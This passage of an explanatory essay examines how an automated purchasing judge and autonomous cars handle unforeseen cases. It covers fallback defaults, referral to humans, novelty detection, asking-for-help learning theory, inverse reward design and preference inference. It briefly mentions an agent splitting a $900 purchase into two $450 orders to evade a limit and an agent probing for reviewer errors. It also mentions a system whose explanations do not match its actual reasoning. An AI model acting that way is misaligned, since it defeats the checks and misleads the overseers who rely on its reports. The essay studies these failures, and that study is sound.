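Some of the missing facts were available. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact and could see that it was already pulling over. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise staff said that tracking the pedestrian through this collision was impractical, using terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable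 shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. He recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and locate every pedestrian, including any underneath it, before it moves.

Cruise responded by changing its cars' default action. Krisher (2023) reports that the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, and that the cars would now remain stationary in similar cases. Staying still would have been far better on October 2. Emergency responders who reached the scene asked Cruise to keep the car where it was until they could free the woman.

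But stopping isn't always safe either. A stationary car can block an ambulance or sit on a railway crossing, and Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for stalled cars that blocked traffic and interfered with emergency responders. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the decision to have cars pull over by themselves. The software also has to recognise "similar cases" from its sensors, and it failed to recognise the first one.

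This is a single accident, and the main documents about it come from a company that wanted its permits back. Even so, it shows that a designer can't pick one fallback action and rely on it to be safe. Pulling over was reasonable in the situations the car's designers had in mind, but those didn't include the one in which the car most needed a safe fallback.

### Wrong cases under either default

A default applies only when no rule gives a verdict, so it can't correct a rule's verdict. The one-dollar trial comes from an approved supplier and costs less than $500 today, so the first rule accepts it, and J returns True whether its last line accepts or rejects.

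The same is true of most of the strange orders described earlier. The first rule accepts the projector priced in dinars, the refund for the $4,000 server and the order from the anonymous marketplace. The first-aid rule accepts the defibrillators. Only the order with a blank price reaches the default for unsettled cases, and the offline supplier list triggers the error-handling branch. Changing the default from permit to deny would stop the order with a blank price and perhaps solve the outage problem, but the other four orders would still go through.

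Defaults can't correct wrongful rejections either. The principle that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted would not have helped the German doctor who performed an abortion in 1927 to save a suicidal patient's life, because the criminal code forbade abortion.

Default-deny can still help with wrong cases indirectly, if the department also narrows its accepting rules. Suppose it replaces the first rule with one that accepts only single payments in dollars for items in a catalogue of 200 products. The trial subscription, the projector and the refund no longer satisfy any accepting rule, so they become silent cases and default-deny rejects them, even if nobody in the department has thought about renewals or exchange rates. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is much more useful in this form, because the department only has to describe what it wants and can leave the rest to the default.

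The narrower rule has to check the right things. If the catalogue lists "software" as a product and the code treats today's $1 as a single payment, J will accept the trial again. The catalogue also makes wrongful rejections more common, because J will refuse every useful product that has come onto the market since the last update. The company loses B on each refusal until somebody adds the product or approves the order by hand.

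## Recognising an unforeseen case and referring it to a person

If J has a third verdict, referral, it can pass an order to a person for manual approval. Adding this verdict to the code is trivial, but deciding which cases should get it is much harder because nobody can list the unforeseen ones in advance.

### Three reasons to withhold a verdict

In the strict version of J, the branch marked "no rule applied" returns False. If it returns Refer instead, the signed order for a $600 chair and every other order in the table's three silent rows go to a person. XACML's NotApplicable result also means that no rule applied. Given the properties in the table, this test finds every silent case and no others, because the code only has to check whether any rule applied.

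Runtime verification uses a different third value. A program called a monitor checks a system's events against a written property as they occur. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a monitor that returns "true" if the events so far establish that the run satisfies the property, "false" if they establish that it doesn't, and "?" otherwise. For example, if the property is "the department spends at most $5,000 this month" and orders total $3,000 by the 10th, the monitor returns "?". It then returns "false" if an order brings the total to $5,100, or "true" if the month ends at $4,800.

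For some properties, the monitor always returns "?". Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, notes that no finite record can settle many requirements that something eventually happens. For example, no record can settle whether "the company eventually pays every invoice", because the company might still pay tomorrow. Fischer proposes replacing the verdict with a probabilistic prediction and a confidence score. For invoices, a deadline would be simpler. If the property is "the company pays every invoice within 30 days", the monitor can return "false" on day 31 if an invoice is still unpaid.

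*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) separates "unknown" from "undefined", which means that no continuation of the run would satisfy or violate the property, given what the monitor can observe. Waiting helps only when the result is "unknown". J can wait for an offline list of approved suppliers to come back, but if a marketplace names its seller only after payment, J will never get the name in time.

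None of this detects cases where the specification is silent. The spending limit clearly determines whether the spending in any finished month was allowed, and the monitor only lacks some of the facts.

In machine learning, a classifier usually returns the third value when it is in doubt. It estimates how probable each verdict is and declines to answer if even the most probable one falls below a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this idea to C.-K. Chow in 1957. ("Reject" here means declining to answer, so it corresponds to Refer, not to J's False.) Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener later gave a theory of selective classification, which *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes as a trade-off between risk and coverage. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides, and risk is its error rate on those cases. A classifier that decides 900 of 1,000 orders and gets 9 of them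 wrong has 90% coverage and 1% risk.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline a case, ambiguity and novelty. A threshold on probability mainly detects ambiguity. For example, if managers have so far approved every signed order, a classifier trained on their decisions may accept the $600 chair with high confidence, although no rule covers it.

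| Third verdict | What it detects | What can resolve the case |
|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | Silence | Someone with the authority to make a rule |
| Not enough information yet | Missing facts | Time, or someone who can look them up |
| Too uncertain to decide | Doubt | Someone with better evidence or judgment |

The one-dollar trial subscription would probably trigger none of them, because a rule covers it, every field J reads has a value, and cheap orders from approved suppliers are nearly always fine.

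### When a referral is worth its cost

Let R be the cost of a referral, which includes the reviewer's time and the delay. Assume for now that the reviewer always gives the intended judgment. If p is again the probability that the order is harmful, accepting it costs pH on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p)B. J should refer the order when both costs exceed R, which means

R/H < p < 1 − R/B.

With H = $1,000, B = $10 and R = $5, J should accept below p = 0.5%, reject above 50% and refer in between. At p = 10%, for example, rejecting costs $9 on average and referring costs $5. When H and B are equal, the formula becomes Chow's rule, which is to refer if the probability of the more likely verdict is below 1 − R/B.

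Referral also makes ignorance about p less damaging. With only two verdicts, the department had to know whether p was above or below about 1%. When referral is a third option, knowing only that p is between 1% and 40% is enough to refer the case.

The middle range shrinks as R grows. At the two-verdict threshold, accepting and rejecting both cost BH/(B + H), which is $9.90 here. If a referral costs more than that, J should never make one.

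### How a program detects novelty

One way to recognise an unforeseen case is to write down what the authors considered and refer everything else to a person. The finance department could require that the currency is dollars, that the total is positive and that the order names at least one supplier. These checks would catch the projector priced in dinars, the server refund and the anonymous marketplace seller. Anyone can read the list and see what it covers, but someone has to think of each check.

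The program can also represent each order as a list of numbers and refer a new order to a person if the nearest past order is too far away. With a neural network, researchers call these numbers features and usually take them from the layer just before the output.

A third method trains several models on the same past orders and refers an order to a person when the models disagree. Training on the same data should make the models agree on ordinary orders, but they can still differ on others. However, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that as a model receives more ordinary data, its uncertainty about its parameters shrinks for all inputs, including those it has never encountered. In their experiment, a detector that relied on this uncertainty got worse as the training set grew.

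### How well the detectors work

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random novel case as more unusual than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on neural networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness. Each test trained a network without one group of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, then checked whether the detector could pick out that group. Across 264 combinations of task, network and missing group, the best detector's average score was 0.531, and every detector's median was within 0.01 of chance.

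Some of these failures may be harmless. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's predictions were no worse on the missing group, so a warning would have had little value. Where they were worse, detectors based on distance or density did better the larger the gap in accuracy. But even when the test was whether the detectors helped the network avoid its worst predictions, they achieved on average only 14% to 37% of the possible improvement over withholding predictions at random.

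Most of these methods come from image classification, where they also perform poorly. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with detectors that treat low confidence as a sign of novelty. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images would pass, and on average more than 60% of novel images passed too. A language model that classified the relation between two sentences with 96% accuracy also let through at least 92% of the examples from a question-answering dataset when the threshold was set the same way.

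A more accurate model does not necessarily detect novelty better. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 versions of the same network, using 21 detectors and eight sets of novel images. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard version, about 76%, and then declined slightly. The more useful finding is that the best detector depended on how the network had been trained, so a company that updates its model has to test its detector again. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) similarly finds that the best detector changes from one domain to another.

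*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) tests complete systems that choose between executing an action, asking a person and refusing. It trains its own router on eight online services and tests it on a ninth, an email service with different risks, such as forwarding messages to an outside domain. The router chose correctly 85% of the time, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 76% for GPT-5.5. Some small models effectively did not distinguish between cases; one always asked, and another never refused.

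A classifier's confidence scores also become less reliable when conditions change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) examined this using artificial data and a cancer-detection task whose test images came from a different hospital, and describes the classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong". A threshold that gives 1% risk on last year's orders may therefore give a much higher risk on orders from a new kind of supplier, with no increase in referrals to warn anyone.

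### Why wrong cases look familiar

Like J, a detector can't tell two orders apart if its input omits the difference between them. One approved supplier sells a pencil for $1, and another offers the trial subscription for $1. Neither order has a signature. A detector that reads only supplier approval, price and signature gets the same input for the trial as for the pencil, a known example, so the distance between them is zero. Five models that read the same three fields would also agree about the trial.

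The same thing happens with learned features. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily, and a distance-based detector scored 0.537. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng call the equivalent problem in materials an "encoder bottleneck". They checked for it by training a separate classifier on the network's features, with labels showing which materials were novel. In some tasks even this classifier couldn't separate the novel materials from the others, so the features would have given a better detector of the usual kind almost no information to use.

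Giving the detector the supplier's whole web page would help, since the page presumably mentions the renewal. But the page would also contain many irrelevant details, any of which could make a harmless order look unusual. When Li and colleagues kept only the features most useful for finding a particular set of novel images, one distance-based detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The features that worked best for one set did worse on others, so choosing them well requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

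A summary of the page can also omit the renewal. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) studies models that predict what a web page will show after an action, so that another program can decide whether to execute the action, block it or ask about it. It finds that a plausible prediction can still omit the information the decision should depend on. Training models to preserve that information didn't necessarily improve the decisions.

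Some wrong cases aren't even unusual. When an agent splits a $900 purchase in two, each $450 order looks like hundreds of legitimate ones.

The department can still find such cases by reviewing a random sample of the orders J accepts, because the sample is chosen without regard to any feature of the order. Suppose 10 of 10,000 accepted orders are trials of this kind. Reviewing 5% of the 10,000 gives about a 40% chance of including at least one trial (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40) and costs $2,500 at $5 per order. This is a slow and expensive way to find one kind of error, but the department needs to find only one such trial to write a rule.

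### What theory says about asking for help

A learner that must always act can't be safe in every possible new situation. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee under arbitrary change must either assume some structure in the problem or let the learner decline to act in some cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse what a learner can achieve when it can consult a mentor.

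In their model, the learner faces T inputs in turn. For each, it either acts or asks the mentor, who immediately shows it what to do. The payoff μ at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable mistake, at that step. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The learner's regret is the mentor's product minus its own, so a regret near zero means the learner is almost as safe as the mentor.

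Their first result is negative. If the share of inputs the learner asks about shrinks to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To prove this, they divide the inputs into many sections and set which action is safe in each one independently. The learner has to guess in most sections because it never asks about them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but the risks accumulate until a catastrophe is almost certain.

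The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The problem must also allow "local generalization", meaning that advice about one input is nearly as good for a similar one:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and L is a constant. The algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers and usually follows it. Before taking an action, it finds the nearest input on which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if that input is too far away. Both its regret and the share of inputs on which it asks for help go to zero as T grows.

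*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a learner whose actions change the situations it meets later and who must also earn a high reward. If n numbers describe each situation, the number of requests for help over T steps grows no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the share of steps with a request shrinks at least about as fast as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

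The share falls slowly as the number of steps grows. Ignoring constants, its upper bound after a million steps is about 3% when n = 1 and 53% when n = 10. With n = 10, the bound reaches 1% only after 10^44 steps. A real learner might ask less often than these bounds allow, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with existing data would help considerably. They call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

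The local generalization assumption is the more serious obstacle for a judge function. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, advice about a 3 mm spot could be dangerous for a 3.1 mm one, and an encoding that treats size as a single number would violate the assumption. They reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The learner needn't know the encoding, but it must be able to measure distances in it, an ability they compare to having a perfect novelty detector. The encoded distance between the trial subscription and the pencil is zero, so the assumption requires the manager's answer about the pencil to be just as safe for the trial. The guarantee doesn't apply because that answer is less safe for the trial.

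In both papers, the learner also has a mentor from the first step. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for a harder situation, in which an agent trains without experts and, once in use, has to decide when to hand control to one.

### When many cars ask at once

The theorems limit the total number of requests but not how many arrive at once, and they assume that the mentor answers before the learner has to act. A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed what can happen when that assumption fails. According to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

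Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it proceeds. One Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. In some cases, the delayed responses added to congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park.

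Waymo had therefore foreseen dark traffic lights and had a rule for them. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and it says they worked in smaller outages. It hadn't prepared adequately for thousands of dark lights on the same day. The account is the company's own and doesn't give the number of requests, the size of the staff or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell how far the backlog explains the stopped cars.

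A queue can fail quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose the finance department's reviewers can handle 60 referrals an hour and normally receive 40. Then a supplier changes its catalogue, and referrals rise to 180 an hour. After two hours, 240 referrals are waiting, and a new one has to wait four hours. Even if arrivals then fall back to 40 an hour, the reviewers need 12 hours to clear the queue.

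R therefore rises with the length of the wait. If each hour of delay costs $2, a four-hour wait raises R from $5 to $13, which is above the $9.90 limit. J should then stop referring new orders and either accept or reject them. So a company that adds a third verdict still needs a sensible default, which it will use when conditions are most unusual. A car that waits for an answer is producing a null output while it waits.

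Stanford CIS, a Stanford Law School centre that studies technology and society, adds that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. Helping each car separately may not clear such a jam.

Waymo responded by updating its cars with information about regional power outages, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The finance department could likewise group referrals with a common cause and ask one question about all of them. This would shorten the queue, but a wrong answer would affect every order in the group.

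### Whether the person can judge the case

The cost rule was based on a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that the reviewer rightly approves every harmless order but also approves one in ten harmful orders. Referring an order now costs R + 0.1pH, or 5 + 100p dollars. J should still accept when p is below about 0.6%, but it should now reject when p is above 4.5% instead of 50%, so this modest error rate removes most of the range in which referral made sense. At p = 10%, for example, rejecting costs $9 and referring costs $15.

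An agent that tries repeatedly will find a reviewer's errors just as it finds J's. Its attempts also use up the reviewer's time, and a tired reviewer probably misses more.

The reviewer's accuracy also depends on what the referral contains. If the message about the trial subscription includes the supplier's terms and J's reason for referring the order, a manager has a real chance of noticing the renewal. The department could measure how often reviewers miss harmful orders by adding a few that it knows are harmful, though this only tests for kinds of harm that somebody has thought of.

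There may be nobody who can judge a truly new kind of case. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure their learner against the mentor, so low regret doesn't rule out a catastrophe if the mentor would cause one. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

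## Formalising gap-filling as inference about what the authors wanted

A reviewer who receives a referral tries to work out what the finance department would want. A program that could do the same would settle strange orders without waiting for anyone. It would need a definition of what to infer, and the best-known one is more than two thousand years old.

### Aristotle's corrected law

In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that laws are general, but that on some matters no general statement is always correct. A lawgiver therefore writes down what holds in most cases, "being quite aware that it does not hold good for all". When an exception comes up, Aristotle thinks it right to correct the law as the lawgiver would if he were present, and as he would have written it if he had thought of the case. Aristotle calls this correction equity and blames neither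 the law nor the lawgiver for the need for it.

This is very nearly the definition of J*. Translators differ over whether Aristotle means cases where the rule is wrong or cases where it is silent, but the remedy is the same for both. In the version above, the case is an exception to the rule, so the rule is wrong about it. In *Justice*, another translation of the same book, the case is "not covered by" the general statement, which sounds more like silence.

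The definition also contains two tests that can disagree. Suppose a reliable employee requests the one-dollar trial subscription and promises to cancel it before it renews. A finance manager might accept this one order but, when writing a rule for all trials, reject them because many people forget to cancel. J* is a verdict on a single case, so it follows the first test. A program that predicts which clause the department would have written could therefore get this order wrong.

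To compute J*, a program needs a set of candidate intentions and a way to treat the written rules as evidence for or against each one. It also has to act sensibly while it is still uncertain which intention is correct.

### The written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) provides such a method for a robot with a reward function. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works on maps of dirt and grass, but never thinks about lava. When the robot encounters lava, her reward gives it no reason to go around.

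Their method treats the reward that Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the maps she had in mind. Each path ξ that the robot could take has features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on each terrain, and its reward is the weighted sum wᵀφ(ξ). Alice's true weights are w*, which the robot doesn't know. She writes the weights w̃ for a training world M̃. If φ̃ stands for the average features of the paths the robot would take in M̃ under w̃, then w*ᵀφ̃ measures how well those paths serve her true aims. The model assumes that

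P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃).

The number β describes how good Alice is at writing rewards for M̃. If β is 0, she is equally likely to write any reward, and if β is very large, she nearly always writes one of the best for M̃. Situations outside M̃ don't appear in the formula, so even with a very large β she can write a reward that fails on lava.

Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each candidate w:

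P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w).

P(w) is the prior, the robot's probability for w before it sees Alice's reward. Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β wᵀφ̃′) over every reward she could have written, where φ̃′ is the average behaviour each would produce. Dividing by Z̃(w) keeps the robot from favouring weights that make all paths look good, because a candidate w then gains probability only if the behaviour from Alice's reward scores higher under w than the behaviour from the alternatives would. Z̃ is hard to compute because the robot must plan a route for each alternative, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling some of the alternatives or by treating Alice as if she had demonstrated β paths with the average features φ̃.

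They compare this inference to the way people understand speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. But silence about something is informative only if the authors had it in mind, which is why the formula includes M̃. A careless reader of the purchasing rules could miss this and conclude that the department has no objection to renewals, since it never mentioned any.

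### Avoiding lava

Once the robot has a range of possible rewards, it still has to choose a path. Maximising the average reward would amount to acting on a single set of averaged weights, which throws away the information about doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample W of weights from the posterior and choose the path that does best in its worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over w in W of wᵀφ(ξ) ].

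They tested this on small simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. Because no training path crossed lava, weights that penalise it heavily were as probable as weights that ignore it. Any path through lava therefore had a bad worst case, so the robot went around it. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through the lava.

In a second test, the robot had two sensors that gave matching readings for every square of the training map. On the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The written reward used only one sensor, but using the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot preferred the target that both sensors identified.

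In two harder tests, the robot received 50 noisy numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. When Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers, the cautious robot still avoided lava much as before. When she first used a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse. The literal robot was misled because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot's inference used squares that the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to find weights that fit Alice's reward and to estimate the uncertainty in those weights.

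In these experiments, the researchers drew the rewards at random or fixed them in advance, and left tests with rewards written by human designers to later work. They also modelled Alice's errors as random, but a real engineer may make the same kind of mistake every time.

The worst-case rule also needs a baseline, because a reward means little without something to compare it with. If doing nothing scores zero under every candidate reward, the robot acts only when acting scores above zero under all of them. Like default-deny, this is a poor policy when doing nothing is harmful, because the robot stays idle if acting scores below zero under even one candidate. In the lava experiments, the best baseline was average behaviour on the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps and expect the right baseline to vary.

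### Two intentions behind the same rules

The method carries over to J with small changes. Let D be the orders that the finance department had in mind, and let θ be a candidate intention. For any function J that the department could have written, let s(J, θ) be the number of orders in D on which J gives the verdict that θ favours. Then

P(J | θ, D) = exp(β s(J, θ)) / Σ exp(β s(J′, θ)),

where the sum runs over all the functions J′ that it could have written.

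Suppose the department could have either of two intentions, which differ only about the one-dollar trial. Under the first, it is indifferent to automatic renewal and would accept the trial, while under the second, it opposes unsigned renewals above $500 and would reject the trial. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the department could have written only the current J or a longer version with a rule against such renewals.

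None of the 1,000 orders in D renewed, so the two functions give the same verdict on all of them. Each therefore has a probability of 0.5 under either intention. If the program started out 70% confident that the department opposes renewals, its confidence after reading J is

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7.

The posterior equals the prior, and it would still do so if D included another 10,000 ordinary orders or if the department were more careful, with a higher β. This result is correct, because J contains no evidence about renewals, but it doesn't identify which intention is right.

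The result is very different if D contains a single trial subscription. With β = 3, the probability that a department that opposes renewals would have written the current J is then only 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%, compared with about 95% for an indifferent one. Confidence that the department opposes renewals falls from 70% to 10%, even though J's code is the same in both examples. A program can't distinguish the two examples unless the department keeps a record of the orders it considered. This record is easy to keep alongside J but hard to reconstruct later.

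As before, a bad order costs $1,000, blocking a good one costs $10 and a referral costs $5. If there is a 70% chance that the department opposes the trial, J should reject it. At 10%, accepting would cost $100 on average and rejecting $9, so J should refer it. The worst-case rule ignores how probable each intention is, so it would reject the trial in both cases if any intention in the sample opposed it.

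J's other rules are a natural source for the 70%, as in Rodríguez's method of reconstructing a legislator's values from neighbouring rules. But a program can use the rule against unsigned orders above $500 as evidence about renewals only if its prior connects the two. If the prior treats every preference as independent, so that a dislike of grass is no evidence about lava, the neighbouring rules don't help.

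The two-sensor experiment also has a counterpart in purchasing. For every order in D, the amount due today equals the total the company commits to pay. A $500 limit on either amount would have given the same verdicts, so D supports both readings of "price" equally. For the trial, the amount due today is $1 and the first year costs $9,901. A program that considered both readings would find that they give different verdicts and could refer the order, even though no candidate intention mentions renewal.

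Authors can also provide more evidence by considering more kinds of situation. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines them as separate observations about one underlying aim. It reports that this reduces the designers' work and improves the results. The finance department could similarly write separate rules for furniture, travel and software. The software rules would probably settle the question of renewals, because anyone who writes them has to look at how suppliers sell software.

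### What the candidates have to include

Inference can only choose among the candidate rewards that somebody supplied. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a prior that gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot saw each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would express what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes little about the possible rewards except that a program has a prior over them and can approximate the posterior, which leaves most of the difficulty in choosing the prior.

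The experiment without terrain labels shows that nobody has to name the missing property in advance. The robot had no feature for lava, but the 50 numbers differed on lava squares, and some candidate weights responded to the difference. If i and o contain the supplier's terms, a program might detect the renewal in the same way. If J receives only supplier approval, price and signature, every candidate will give the same result for the trial as for a $1 pencil.

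Including every imaginable intention would be a mistake. If all the staplers in D were grey, the intention "buy no green staplers" fits the evidence perfectly. A worst-case rule that accounts for such intentions will reject a green stapler and almost anything else that is new in some respect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would steer away from an unexpected pot of gold. They expect it will be essential to ask the designer follow-up questions.

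A useful prior therefore has to make it likely that a purchasing department cares about renewals and unlikely that it cares about green. The inference needs this knowledge as an input, and any employee could supply it. A worker paid only for moving boxes relies on the same knowledge when walking around a vase.

### Telling a preference from a mistake

Suppose 40 trial subscriptions renewed last year and nobody cancelled any of them. The department may have been happy to pay, or people may have forgotten. The payment records would be the same in both cases.

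Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour. They model the person as a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. Her policy, π = p(R), specifies what she does in every situation.

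Any reward can fit any policy, because for every reward some planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour) produces that policy. Even a program that could predict exactly what a person would do in every situation, including situations nobody foresaw, could not deduce what she wants from her behaviour alone. Whatever policy an agent follows on her behalf, some reward that fits her behaviour makes the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

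When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair (p, R) of planner and reward, and they show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem. One very short pair combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Both are about as short as any pair that fits can be, because every such pair must contain enough information to produce π.

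Simplicity also fails to separate a reward from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person who wants the opposite of R but always plans as if they wanted R behaves exactly like a person who wants R. The pair (−p, −R) takes very little more code to write than (p, R), so the two are almost equally simple.

Inverse reward design avoids this problem by assuming that β is positive. Without that assumption, we couldn't tell from the written reward whether Alice is good at her job or perversely bad at it, because replacing w with −w and β with −β leaves the formulas unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because nobody can derive them from observation alone.

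A positive β is hardly controversial for a finance department. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and errors, so people must already share some assumptions beyond simplicity. But their theorem means that collecting more payment records won't settle what to do about the 40 subscriptions. Somebody has to add an assumption, such as that people rarely want to pay for software nobody has opened in six months.

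Other parts of their argument are less certain. The results about simplicity hold only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that a sensible account of human preferences is more complex than the trivial ones is a conjecture with only qualitative support. In one of their examples, anchoring, an irrelevant number changes how much people are willing to pay, and a correct planner would have to include the exact size of this effect for wine and for chocolate.

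Asking the department what it wants is an obvious and usually good remedy, but it assumes that the answer is sincere and considered. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### Concepts that come apart

A program may learn an intention correctly and still be unable to apply it, because the words used to express it no longer fit the situation. Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering, and the task of carrying a concept over to the new situation concept extrapolation. In the AI safety podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he gives the example of a car painted an unfamiliar colour, which is obviously still a car. He says it can be really unclear what to do at the other extreme, when the basic categories people use to describe the world change.

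When the department wrote "manager signed" into its purchasing rules, a signature meant that a manager had looked at the order, so the department had no need to distinguish signing from looking. If managers later let an AI assistant sign routine requests, those requests will be signed without a manager having looked at them.

The February 2026 version of *The Specification Trap* argues that AI systems create such splits in meaning by operating. For example, a system trained to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly, may learn to write clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" can then mean either clear or accurate, and more ratings don't help because raters can't reliably tell which meaning an explanation satisfies. The paper concludes that updating a specification changes the trap but doesn't remove it.

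That conclusion seems too strong for the signature. The department could immediately say which meaning it intended, and a log could record whether a manager opened the order. Transparency is harder because no available measurement distinguishes the two meanings. A program that kept both as candidates could represent its uncertainty between them, but it couldn't identify which explanations to doubt.

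*The Specification Trap* argues that asking a specification's authors how they want such conflicts resolved leads either to endless questions or to an arbitrary stopping point, because these higher-order preferences are values too and can conflict in the same way. The arbitrariness is harmless in a department whose head has the final say, but the objection is serious for a system that affects millions of people who disagree.

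### The verdict after long reflection

Some researchers have tried to define the right answer without first listing candidate intentions. Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, which means specifying a procedure for working out what to value instead of specifying the values.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gives a mathematical version of this idea. He claims that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences when a system pursues it without restrictions. He doesn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

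The definition begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain. An exhaustive search could find this model by looking for one that explains detailed brain scans. The definition then places the simulated person in an imaginary environment with vast computing power and plenty of time to think. The AI system's goal is whatever the person specifies at the end. For purchasing, J*(i, o) would be the verdict a simulated finance manager reached after studying the order for as long as she liked.

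The definition doesn't require anyone to carry out the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is a definite number even though nobody will ever count those primes.

The same essay objects that the modelling decisions hide value judgments. Leaving hunger out of the simulation would help the simulated person think clearly and be generous, but it might also remove a source of sympathy for others. Someone must also decide whose brain to simulate and for how long. Each of these choices could change the verdict, even though they look like engineering questions rather than moral ones.

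Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* worried that a simulated person locked in a box for a lifetime with one moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power could first create a pleasant environment and a community to work with. He conceded that values might still change, and said that discovering he was hypothetical would change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter morally. He later preferred a definition that consults people living in the real world, partly because people in such strange circumstances might reach conclusions that real people would reject.

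*extrapolating values without outsourcing* also argues that the proposal doesn't explain how to reason about values, and formalises only a safe way to hand the problem to simulated people. This is true, and Aristotle doesn't explain how a legislator reaches a decision either, but the omission is less damaging if the aim is only to define J*.

### Questions that nobody sent

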